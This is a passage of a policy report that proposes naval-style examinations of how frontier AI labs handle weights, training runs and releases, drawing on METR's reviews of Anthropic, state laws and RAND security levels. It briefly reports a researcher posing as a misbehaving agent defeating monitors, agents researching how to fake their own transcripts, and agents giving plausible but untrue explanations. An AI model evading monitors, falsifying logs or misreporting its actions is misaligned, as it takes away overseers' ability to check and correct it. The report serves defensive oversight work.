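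In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, so even the best outside audits at that time could not show whether a lab followed its own rules. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. "Leading" might mean, for example, a company that has in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

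AAL-2 was supposed to become feasible by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Much of the delay at the highest levels is technical. For example, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove cryptographically what a large cluster of chips has been doing.

Short-notice visits are also at the top of the scale, although they need no new technology. Navy examiners have long made some of their visits with a few days' warning. The placement makes sense if the purpose of a visit is to finish ruling out deception by the lab. To find out what an ordinary week looks like, an AAL-2 auditor could ask to visit at a few days' notice, and the obstacle would be getting the lab's consent. None of the four levels includes drills for staff, although the auditors do attack the models and, at AAL-4, the verification systems.

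### What METR read at Anthropic

The most informative example of outside review comes from Anthropic, which has repeatedly let METR check its written case that its models are safe enough.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, other internal material, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. That report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Brundage and many co-authors, three of whom work at METR, count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

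The next major review was based on less material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers called their review, published on 20 October, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or blacked out any part, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

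*Misalignment* here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious things without anyone noticing. Later claims are about safeguards, and Anthropic worded some of them cautiously. If a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe. An appendix describes the monitoring of models that staff use internally, the security of the weights, and the review of code changes. (There is also a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks.)

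Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

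The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers reached this conclusion about operating practice through reading alone.

A review that relies on reading documents can go little further than this. The reviewers learned about weaknesses that Anthropic had already noticed and written down. Naval examiners also start with a ship's list of known deficiencies, but they then look for faults that are not on it. Jurkovic and colleagues could not do that because they could not interview the people who run the monitors or look at the alerts.

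According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. This is the closest thing to a naval drill that outsiders are publicly known to have done at a lab with its permission. But it tested software more than people, and a naval drill would also measure what the staff did after an alert.

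### Evaluators inside the building

Access has widened since the summer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under the pledge (quoted and attacked in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), the evaluators are to verify that the company adheres to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. If they do all of this, they will be examining how the company operates.

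Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the access had begun. It gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR published the results of a deeper assessment three weeks later, but it was about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff saw internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers about what the numbers meant. They neither asked for nor received access to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more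 than it had expected.

An examiner of conduct would use much the same methods, and METR's results show why using several helps. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. METR needed the interview to learn this, because a log of experiments does not include the ones nobody ran. But in informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but the polls alone would have been very misleading.

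METR could also compare the private records with what the public had read. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

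Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

This assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in its length, interviews and use of internal records. But it covered only one question about the company, and METR doesn't appear to have published an assessment of whether Anthropic's staff follow its safety procedures. The arrangement inside the offices is less than two months old, so it would be unfair to read much into the lack of one yet.

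Outsiders have seen less at the other labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. At OpenAI, the outside investigators of the July break-in had a short visit and a narrow remit. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

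Some people who see a valuable role for outside scrutiny think that talk of auditing is premature. They include Cotra, one of the investigators who went to OpenAI in the summer. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

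Her objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but weaker against one who checks conduct, because many claims about conduct are easy to state and to refute. For example, an auditor can check whether the lab withdrew a contractor's access on the day the contract ended. An auditor could establish thousands of facts like this without knowing whether the model is dangerous. That makes auditing conduct attractive, but it also means the results shouldn't be mistaken for a measurement of risk.

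### Security certificates

Labs already pay outsiders to check some facts of that sort. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose that they have SOC 2 Type 2 reports, a standard type of report from American accountants. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, whereas a Type 1 report covers only their design on a single date. The auditor might pick a sample of people who left the company and check how soon each lost access to its systems. Both companies also hold certificates under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, and in January 2025 Anthropic announced one under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI.

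Auditors do inspect operating practice at these labs, and people who write about AI oversight probably pay these audits too little attention. But the company decides which services the auditor will cover, and the reports are mainly meant to reassure the businesses that buy its products. Customers can usually read the full report only under a confidentiality agreement. The public therefore can't tell how far the auditors looked at the computers that hold unreleased weights or carry out training runs.

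The criteria also mostly cover data protection and service security. A lab could probably meet all of them while using an automated grader that rewarded a model for cheating during training, or while going ahead with a launch despite the doubts of experienced testers, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and the European Union has a voluntary code. Only one of the four requires an audit of the company.

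| Law or code | Applies | Outside check | Must an outsider observe the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | None required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit | Not expressly; the auditor chooses the method |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, for companies that sign | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | No |

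California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law is broadly similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Officials in both states can compare what a company publishes with what it reports to them. If a lab quietly ignored its own framework, officials would probably find out from an incident, an employee or a journalist.

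The Illinois law goes further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally titled, applies its audit rule to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. In that section, the developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company

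- secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders
- reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round its oversight.

These subjects cover a good part of what this report calls operational conduct. Because the law requires a developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, the auditor has to assess what the company did. If a framework says that two people must approve any copying of weights, the auditor has to check whether the company followed that rule, not just confirm that the rule is written down. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes a move from transparency to verification, in which developers must show that their processes work as intended.

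The text is much less definite about how the auditor should find this out. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may forbid the auditor to copy or remove them, restrict note-taking, and insist that the auditor read them on its premises, which the audit clause mentions nowhere else. The clause doesn't require the auditor to interview anyone, watch anyone work or run a drill.

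The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may fill some of the gap. In financial auditing, those standards include observing work and questioning staff as ways to gather evidence, so a conscientious auditor would probably do both. But the Act's text would still allow an auditor to produce a compliant report from the lab's files alone.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The auditor must also describe the methods and information behind the report. This could be the most useful requirement in the clause, because readers will be able to see whether an auditor talked to staff or only reviewed paperwork.

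Two features of the law will limit what even a good auditor can find. The first is that the developer writes the framework it is audited against, whereas naval crews do not write the standards that the NPEB applies to them. A company that promises little has few commitments to break, so once audits begin, its lawyers will have a reason to replace "two people approve" with "appropriate approval".

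The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft of weights that hurt nobody. The framework has to cover how the company responds to critical incidents, but not the minor ones that naval examiners read about in a crew's own write-ups. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act. An auditor could still ask about minor incidents to check whether the controls work, if the developer had kept a record of them.

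Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and details that bear on security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A developer could instead comply with a federal law that requires equivalent audits, if Illinois designates one.

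Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code also provides for outside security reviews in some circumstances. Brundage and colleagues judged that it covers more kinds of risk than the Californian and New York laws do, including the whole range of misuse and unintended behaviour. But the code mainly calls for outsiders to test models, and the regulator otherwise learns about a company's practice from documents the company sends in.

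### Auditors on the payroll

Other proposals would have a lab examine itself more seriously. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued that the leading developers need an internal audit function, a team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it is checking. Large banks have long had such teams. Schuett reasoned that senior managers can be wrong about whether their own safeguards work, and that without an internal audit team the board hears about those safeguards mainly from the same managers.

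Under the EU code, signatories should make somebody responsible for assurance about how the company handles the most serious risks, with support from an internal audit team or something equivalent. In Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, send monthly updates to any employee who makes a report, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary.

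Internal auditors could see far more than any visitor because they would be there all year, could read sensitive records without weeks of negotiation, and would know which teams were under pressure. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and outsiders rarely see their findings. Naval Reactors deals with the same problem by grading each site's self-assessment. None of the four laws and codes requires an outsider to grade a lab's internal audit, although an Illinois auditor assessing internal controls could reasonably decide to.

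Nobody appears to have proposed a naval-style examination of AI labs by name. Brundage and colleagues drew their main lessons from food and product testing, safety-critical engineering and aviation, penetration testing, and financial auditing, and Amodei drew his from banking. The work Anthropic has begun with METR resembles Naval Reactors' resident field offices, but no lab yet has a counterpart to the ORSE.

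## What would an examination of weights, runs and releases consist of?

The examination outlined here is hypothetical. It combines naval practice with published security guidance and proposals for auditing AI companies. Any organization that tried it would probably change much of it after the first visit.

Suppose eight examiners spend ten working days at a lab once a year, and a smaller team visits before an unusually large training run or release. They read records, watch people work, run three drills and interview staff. The annual visit gives them 80 person-days, which isn't much. A sample audit plan in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) allots 80 days to incident response alone. The examiners would have to check a few things thoroughly and leave others for the following year.

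### Which rules apply?

Naval examiners judge a crew against written procedures. Examiners at a lab would first have to establish which documents count as rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against its own safety and security policies, the regulations that apply to it and the best practice in its industry. Examiners of conduct would also ask for working instructions, such as the guide an on-call engineer follows when a training run goes wrong. These are probably the most useful rules. If a lab has not written them down, the examiners would report that as their first finding.

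Published commitments are easier to get but harder to apply. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks from highly capable models. An examiner can't tell from a log whether an engineer met that standard. But the document also says that senior staff recommend safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. An examiner can check the files on past launches to see whether the company followed that process.

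Some commitments are incomplete. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to a model that reached "Critical", the framework's highest capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unless OpenAI had specified a response in the meantime, examiners who visited that summer would have found no rule for what the company should do about such a model.

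The rules also change often. Anthropic issued version 3.2 of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on 29 April 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. An examiner who selects a decision from May has to judge it by the text in force then.

Weights have the most detailed outside guidance. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes five security levels (SLs), each adding measures to the one below. A lab at SL3 could probably stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. A lab at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, though RAND thought no lab could do this yet. Many of the measures are specific enough to check.

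| Level | A measure that examiners could check |
|---|---|
| SL1 | A log records which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Nobody can edit the log of sensitive actions afterwards |
| SL3 | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people can make one |
| SL4 | The lab tries to extract its own weights, as a test of its defences |
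| SL5 | Nobody has unsupervised access to the place where the lab stores the weights |

These benchmarks are a rough guide to how much security a set of measures provides, and RAND warned that they are not a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since begun to write a standard for the top level. Their preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware.

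RAND's levels also deal only with theft, not with *integrity*, the assurance that nobody has secretly altered a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, develop voluntary security standards that cover both. Until such standards exist, examiners will have much less guidance for examining a training run than for examining where the lab stores the trained model.

### Weak rules

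If examiners check only whether a lab follows its own rules, they can make bad practice look respectable. Suppose a policy lets any researcher copy weights to a laptop as long as they record the copy. If everyone records their copies, the examiners will report full compliance, and the lab can quote that finding in its next security statement.

Labs can also weaken their own rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, notes that the company has always been able to revise its policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that before version 3 the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. That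 may be good strategy, but examiners can't hold a lab to a commitment it has withdrawn.

Examiners can answer much of this objection by judging separately, for each subject, whether staff follow the rule and whether the rule is good enough. Internal auditors already work this way. Gomez and colleagues distinguish how well a company has designed a control from how well the control operates. In the laptop example, the examiners would record excellent compliance with an unacceptable rule.

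An examiner can sometimes judge a rule with arithmetic alone. One option RAND describes for SL3 is to let researchers run any code on the weights but limit how much data can leave the system, for example to a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes. RAND also suggests that a lab could give each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes could leave in a year, 60 times the first limit. That would take 50 colluding researchers, or an intruder who controlled every account, so the quota may still be reasonable. But an examiner who only checked that the lab had set a quota would miss how far it could exceed the 1% limit.

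Other judgements are harder because experts disagree. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A lab marked down for giving 60 people access will point out that the examiner has taken a side in that dispute.

A short list of minimum rules for every lab, written by someone other than the visiting team, would help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a government scheme that mixes prescriptive requirements with requirements about outcomes. For weights, a prescriptive rule might require two people to approve each copy, and an outcome rule might require the lab to be able to locate every copy within an hour. The one-hour rule would still apply if the lab redesigned its whole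 storage system, and examiners could test it with a drill.

The objection is therefore a good reason never to publish a compliance grade by itself, but a weaker reason to avoid examining labs without good rules, because the examiners may be the first outsiders to read the rules staff actually use.

### Weights

The examiners would start with a list of everyone who can read, use or copy the weights. They should take it from the permission system, since the security team's list may be out of date, and compare it with personnel records to find people who have left or changed jobs. An examiner would not need to understand neural networks to report, for example, that the system lists 63 people who can copy the weights when the head of security believes there are 20.

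Next, the examiners would check the records of access grants, full copies and emergency overrides to see who requested each one, why, who approved it and when the access ended. Under RAND's SL3, nobody has permanent access, and people have to renew their permissions periodically. In a simple case, the examiners might find an engineer who got access for two weeks of debugging and still has it eight months later. These records could also help a thief, so the examiners would read them in what Gomez and colleagues call a *clean room*, on isolated computers at the lab that log the reader's activity and don't allow copying.

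The examiner should follow an access request from the first message to the final approval and watch whether the approver reads it or just clicks. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the people who approve sensitive actions, to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation may also help because two colleagues who approve each other's requests every day stop reading them. The examiner should also ask an engineer to show how they would make an urgent change at night with no colleague available. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval, and an emergency route is an obvious place to look for a bypass.

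For the drill, the examiners tell the security officer on duty that an outsider claims to have a copy of the newest model. Staff have to decide whether the claim is plausible, account for every copy, cut off access where necessary, preserve the evidence and tell management. They investigate for real but simulate any step that would disrupt customers. The lab lists those steps beforehand, as in the U.S. Navy's rehearsals. RAND advises labs to report even a suspected severe breach to law enforcement, so a few senior people have to know that it is a drill and stop it before anyone makes that call.

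The examiners time each step and note whether the person who first suspects a theft can cut off access alone. If cutting access would take a product offline, someone has to decide quickly whether to do it, and the drill shows whether the staff know who makes that decision.

Interviews follow the naval pattern, one person at a time, with a ban on discussing the questions until everyone has finished. Useful questions would be ones that a policy document can't answer:

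- When did you last refuse someone access, and what happened afterwards?
- If you needed the weights tonight and nobody could approve it, what would you do?
- What would you do if a close colleague kept a private copy?

The head of security and a junior engineer should give roughly the same answer to the question about tonight. If the head of security describes an approval system but the engineer describes asking a friend who has the right permissions, the engineer is probably the better source.

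### Training runs

The file on a run should begin with a plan that names the person in charge, the limits on what the run may do and the conditions under which staff will stop it. The examiners also need the history of changes to the code, the data and the automatic graders, the records of alerts and restarts, and any notes on why staff continued. They should pay particular attention to changes to the graders. Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing the change history for unauthorised or undocumented changes.

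Examiners with a few days would do better to pick several odd events, such as a sudden jump in a score or an outage like the one before the Hugging Face attack, and follow each one through the records to the people who dealt with it, because reading every change would take months.

The examiners should also sit in on a change of shift, preferably an early-morning one. A tired engineer who has seen the same alert many times may not think to mention it to the next person. The examiners should also watch an engineer work through a queue of alerts, since he or she may overlook familiar ones there too.

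OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is evidence that labs can postpone a planned run when their leaders want to, but it doesn't show that an engineer on night duty could stop one already under way.

The second drill tests how quickly and completely the lab can stop a run. The lab sets up a small run for the drill, and an examiner hands the engineer on duty a note saying that a monitor has detected the model trying to reach an outside network. The examiners measure the time until the last process stops. They check whether software restarts the run automatically, as it might after an ordinary crash, and whether any agents that the run started on other machines are still working. Afterwards they compare what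 happened with the lab's written procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

Engineers on a small run don't face the same pressure as on a large one. If a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, every hour of delay costs $100,000, and an engineer aware of that may wait for a manager's approval before stopping it. Examiners would have to ask about this in interviews. They could ask engineers what would make them stop a run without permission, whether anyone has ever done so over a false alarm, and how the managers reacted.

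Two-person approval can do harm here. NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of requiring it when safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible rule would let any qualified person stop a run but require two to restart it.

### Releases

Each release should have a file with the test results, the objections, the decision and the names of the people who made it. The examiners would pick some files at random and add the file for any release that went badly. They would include internal releases.

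Gomez and colleagues describe several tests that suit these files. One is to compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the model the lab tested with that of the model it released. (A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one.) Another is to look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Auditors can also look for occasions when the lab's safety framework stopped or substantially altered a decision. If there have been none in three years, the lab may have had no serious problems, or its staff may treat the framework as paperwork to complete after the decision is made. At OpenAI, the examiners could also read any cases in which leadership rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

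Staff can change a model's standing instructions or filters without changing its weights, as someone at xAI did with Grok, and the fingerprint will still match. So the examiners would also compare the settings at sign-off with those on the live service and ask to see the approval for each difference.

A launch meeting is the natural thing to observe. The examiner notes whether the testers are in the room, whether anyone asks what worried them, and how much of the discussion concerns the launch date. The examiner also reads the minutes of earlier launch meetings to check whether this one was typical.

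In the third drill, the lab withdraws a release and goes back to the previous version, either on a test copy of the service or, if it is confident enough, for a small share of real traffic. The examiners time the decision separately from the technical work. If a withdrawal takes three days to begin, as it did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, the lab can then see whether the time went to the decision or the technical work. The drill may also reveal that nobody kept the old version's filters, or that the lab's own agents are still running on the withdrawn model.

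The testers are the most important people to interview. An examiner could ask each one what they reported that did not reach the launch summary and then look for it in the file.

### How many records to read

Suppose a lab logs 5,000 sensitive actions in a year, and 100 of them, or 2%, break the rules. An examiner reads 150 entries chosen at random. Each has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 150 are clean is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

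1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

(The formula assumes that the examiner could pick the same entry twice. With 5,000 entries this makes almost no difference.)

If only five of the 5,000 actions (0.1%) break the rules, the same sample has only a 14% chance of including one. To bring that chance back to 95%, the examiner would have to read about 2,250 entries, nearly half the log. At ten minutes an entry, 150 entries take 25 hours and 2,250 take 375 hours, which is more than half of the team's 80 days.

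These figures also assume that the examiner recognises every violation. An examiner who misses half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in the 2% case, not 95%. For example, an approval that broke the rules can look normal to an examiner who doesn't know that the approver had moved to another department.

Random sampling can reveal common sloppiness but is likely to miss a rare, serious act. A single unauthorised copy of the weights is enough to cause serious harm, so the examiners should read every entry of the most dangerous types and sample the rest. If the log contains 40 full copies of the weights, 160 emergency overrides and 4,800 routine actions, they can read all 200 copies and overrides and a random 150 of the routine actions. Reading these 350 entries would take about 58 hours.

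### Forged and missing entries

Forgery remains a problem at any sample size, because an examiner may well draw a forged entry but it will look like any other. A missing entry is worse, because the examiner can't draw it at all.

The remedy is to compare the log with an independent trace, meaning evidence that other people or machines produced for some other purpose.

| Record | Independent trace | What a mismatch might mean |
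|---|---|---|
| Log of weight copies | Network and storage meters | Someone made a copy without logging it |
| Approvals by two people | Sign-in and holiday records | Someone used an absent colleague's account |
| List of training runs | Chip-hours billed by the data centre | The list is incomplete |
| Test results for a release | Fingerprint of the live model | The lab tested a different version |

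An examiner has to compare the log and the trace in both directions, checking each log entry against the trace to find things that people wrote down but never did, and checking the trace against the log to find things that they did but never wrote down. On the USS Hampton, comparing the water log with the ship's use of testing supplies might have exposed the invented tests.

Brundage and colleagues call the check on training runs *compute accounting* and warn that it is technically hard to do well. Even a crude version is useful, though. A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the listed runs account for only 6.5 million, the examiners ask about the other 700,000. Maintenance and idle time may explain them. If nobody at the lab can explain the gap, the lab doesn't fully know what its computers are doing, and the examiners should report that even if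 nothing sinister happened.

A trace is independent only if whoever could falsify the log can't also alter the trace. The examiners have to check the permission system to confirm this for both administrators and software agents, some of which have already researched how to fake their own transcripts.

### When agents do the work

In most of the illustration so far, a person took each action. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. They would let models write and run experiments without a full human review of the code, but only in confined environments with no direct access to the weights. They also describe a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat, though this first draft has no measures specifically against it.

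The examiners would first check that they can tell agents and people apart. RAND's lowest level already forbids employees to share accounts, and the same rule should apply to agents. If an agent works under an engineer's login, the log will show the engineer taking thousands of actions they never saw.

With separate accounts, the examiners can see whether the agent stayed within its task and permissions, as well as who gave it the task, who set the permissions, and whether anyone was watching. Suppose an agent deletes a set of training records. If its instructions forbade that, the lab has a problem with the model. The lab also has a problem with its staff if an engineer gave the agent permission to delete anything because narrower permissions were a nuisance to set up, and a better model would then be only part of the fix.

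An examiner can ask an agent why it did something, but should not treat the answer as testimony. The agent may have no memory of the event beyond its records, and it can give a plausible explanation that isn't true. Its transcript and the logs are better evidence. Drills work better than interviews for agents, but the results apply only to the model tested. Navy operators requalify every two years, whereas a lab can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. The new model should have to qualify before it gets the old one's permissions.

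Agents also weaken two-person approval. If one agent proposes a change and another agent running on the same model approves it, both may miss the same errors, which makes the approval less of an independent check. Having a person approve the change helps only if that person has time to think. Someone who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Examiners can calculate the time per change from the log. They can also add a harmless but obviously wrong change to the queue and see whether anyone catches it.

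More agents mean longer logs. A random sample of 150 actions finds a 2% rate of violations as reliably among five million actions as among 5,000. But if only 50 of the five million were serious violations, the sample would have about a 0.15% chance of including one. Nobody can read five million entries, so the examiners would need their own AI tools to search for suspicious ones. Gomez and colleagues note the risk of an infinite regress, in which each automated auditor needs another to check it. An examiner can stop the regress by reading a random sample of the entries that the tool cleared, to estimate how much it misses. The tool should preferably run on a different company's model.

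A person has to answer for what the agents do, because an agent has no career to protect and can't promise that next month's model will behave differently. A reasonable rule would require every group of agents to have a named person on duty who knows what they are working on and can stop them, much as the engineering officer of the watch has charge of a reactor plant. That person can fairly be held responsible for noticing alarms and stopping the agents in time, but not for each action of a thousand agents that work faster than anyone can read. If there were too many agents for one person to realistically supervise, the examiners should record the finding against the executive who approved the arrangement.

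### Grading and rechecking the findings

Before the visit, the lab gives the examiners its self-assessment. As at Naval Reactors, the examiners grade a fault less severely if the self-assessment lists it with a credible plan to fix it than if they discover it themselves. They grade each finding by the harm it could cause, even if none has occurred.

| Grade | Example | What the lab must do | Recheck |
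|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | One person can copy the full weights alone | Close the route immediately and search for past use | Before the examiners leave, and again within 30 days |
| Major | Staff took two hours to halt a run in the drill | Explain the cause and fix it within 60 days | A repeat drill without notice |
| Minor | Three of 150 access grants gave no reason | Correct them and look for others | A new sample at the next examination |

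The lab gets a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, provided that it cannot use this to influence the conclusions. If the lab refuses to show the examiners something without adequate justification, they should assume the worst about what it withheld. Brundage and colleagues recommend both practices.

Every finding then needs a cause, an owner and a deadline. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example in which a lab's incident logs did not contain enough of the conversation to support an investigation, because the company had deleted the data on its normal schedule. Their auditors rate this as a medium risk and suggest keeping data from flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days, with a named owner responsible for making the change by a deadline. Examiners who rely on logs should probably rate the risk higher.

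The answer must also address the cause. If an engineer bypassed an approval, the examiners would want to know why the bypass existed and why it was easier to use than the proper route.

The examiners would grade weights, runs and releases separately, giving each one grade for the practice and one for the rules. A single overall grade could hide a poor record on training runs behind excellent security for weights.

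Examiners repeat the test that produced a finding before they close it, because a revised policy is not evidence that anyone behaves differently. Rechecking can take more work than the original discovery. Suppose 2% of actions broke a rule and the lab says it has cut that to below 0.5%. A sample of 150 actions with no violations would be weak evidence of this, because nearly half of such samples would have none even at a rate of 0.5%. The examiners would need about 600 actions with no violations to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 0.5%.

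Examiners should rate a fault one level more serious if it returns after the lab has reported it fixed. Good results should also expire when what was examined changes. If a lab moves its weights to a new storage system in March, its January grade for storage no longer applies, and the smaller team would have to come back.

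## Who could examine AI labs, and what would make them act on the findings?

A submarine's crew and the officers who examine it work for the same Navy. A bad report has consequences because the director of Naval Reactors also decides who stays in the nuclear programme and whether a new ship's reactor may start. Nobody has that authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are competing companies that can refuse an examination unless a law or contract requires it, and an engineer who leaves one can soon work at another. An examiner would need another source of power, such as a licensing requirement, an insurer, a large customer or pressure from the other labs.

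American electricity companies had a similar problem in 1979, and their solution is the closest precedent.

### The utilities' own examiners

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year and chose Eugene Wilkinson to run it. Wilkinson was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine.

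The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private non-profit organisation with 22 members, including every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian regulator, published in May 2026. The chapter is INPO's account of itself, so it is more reliable on procedures than on results.

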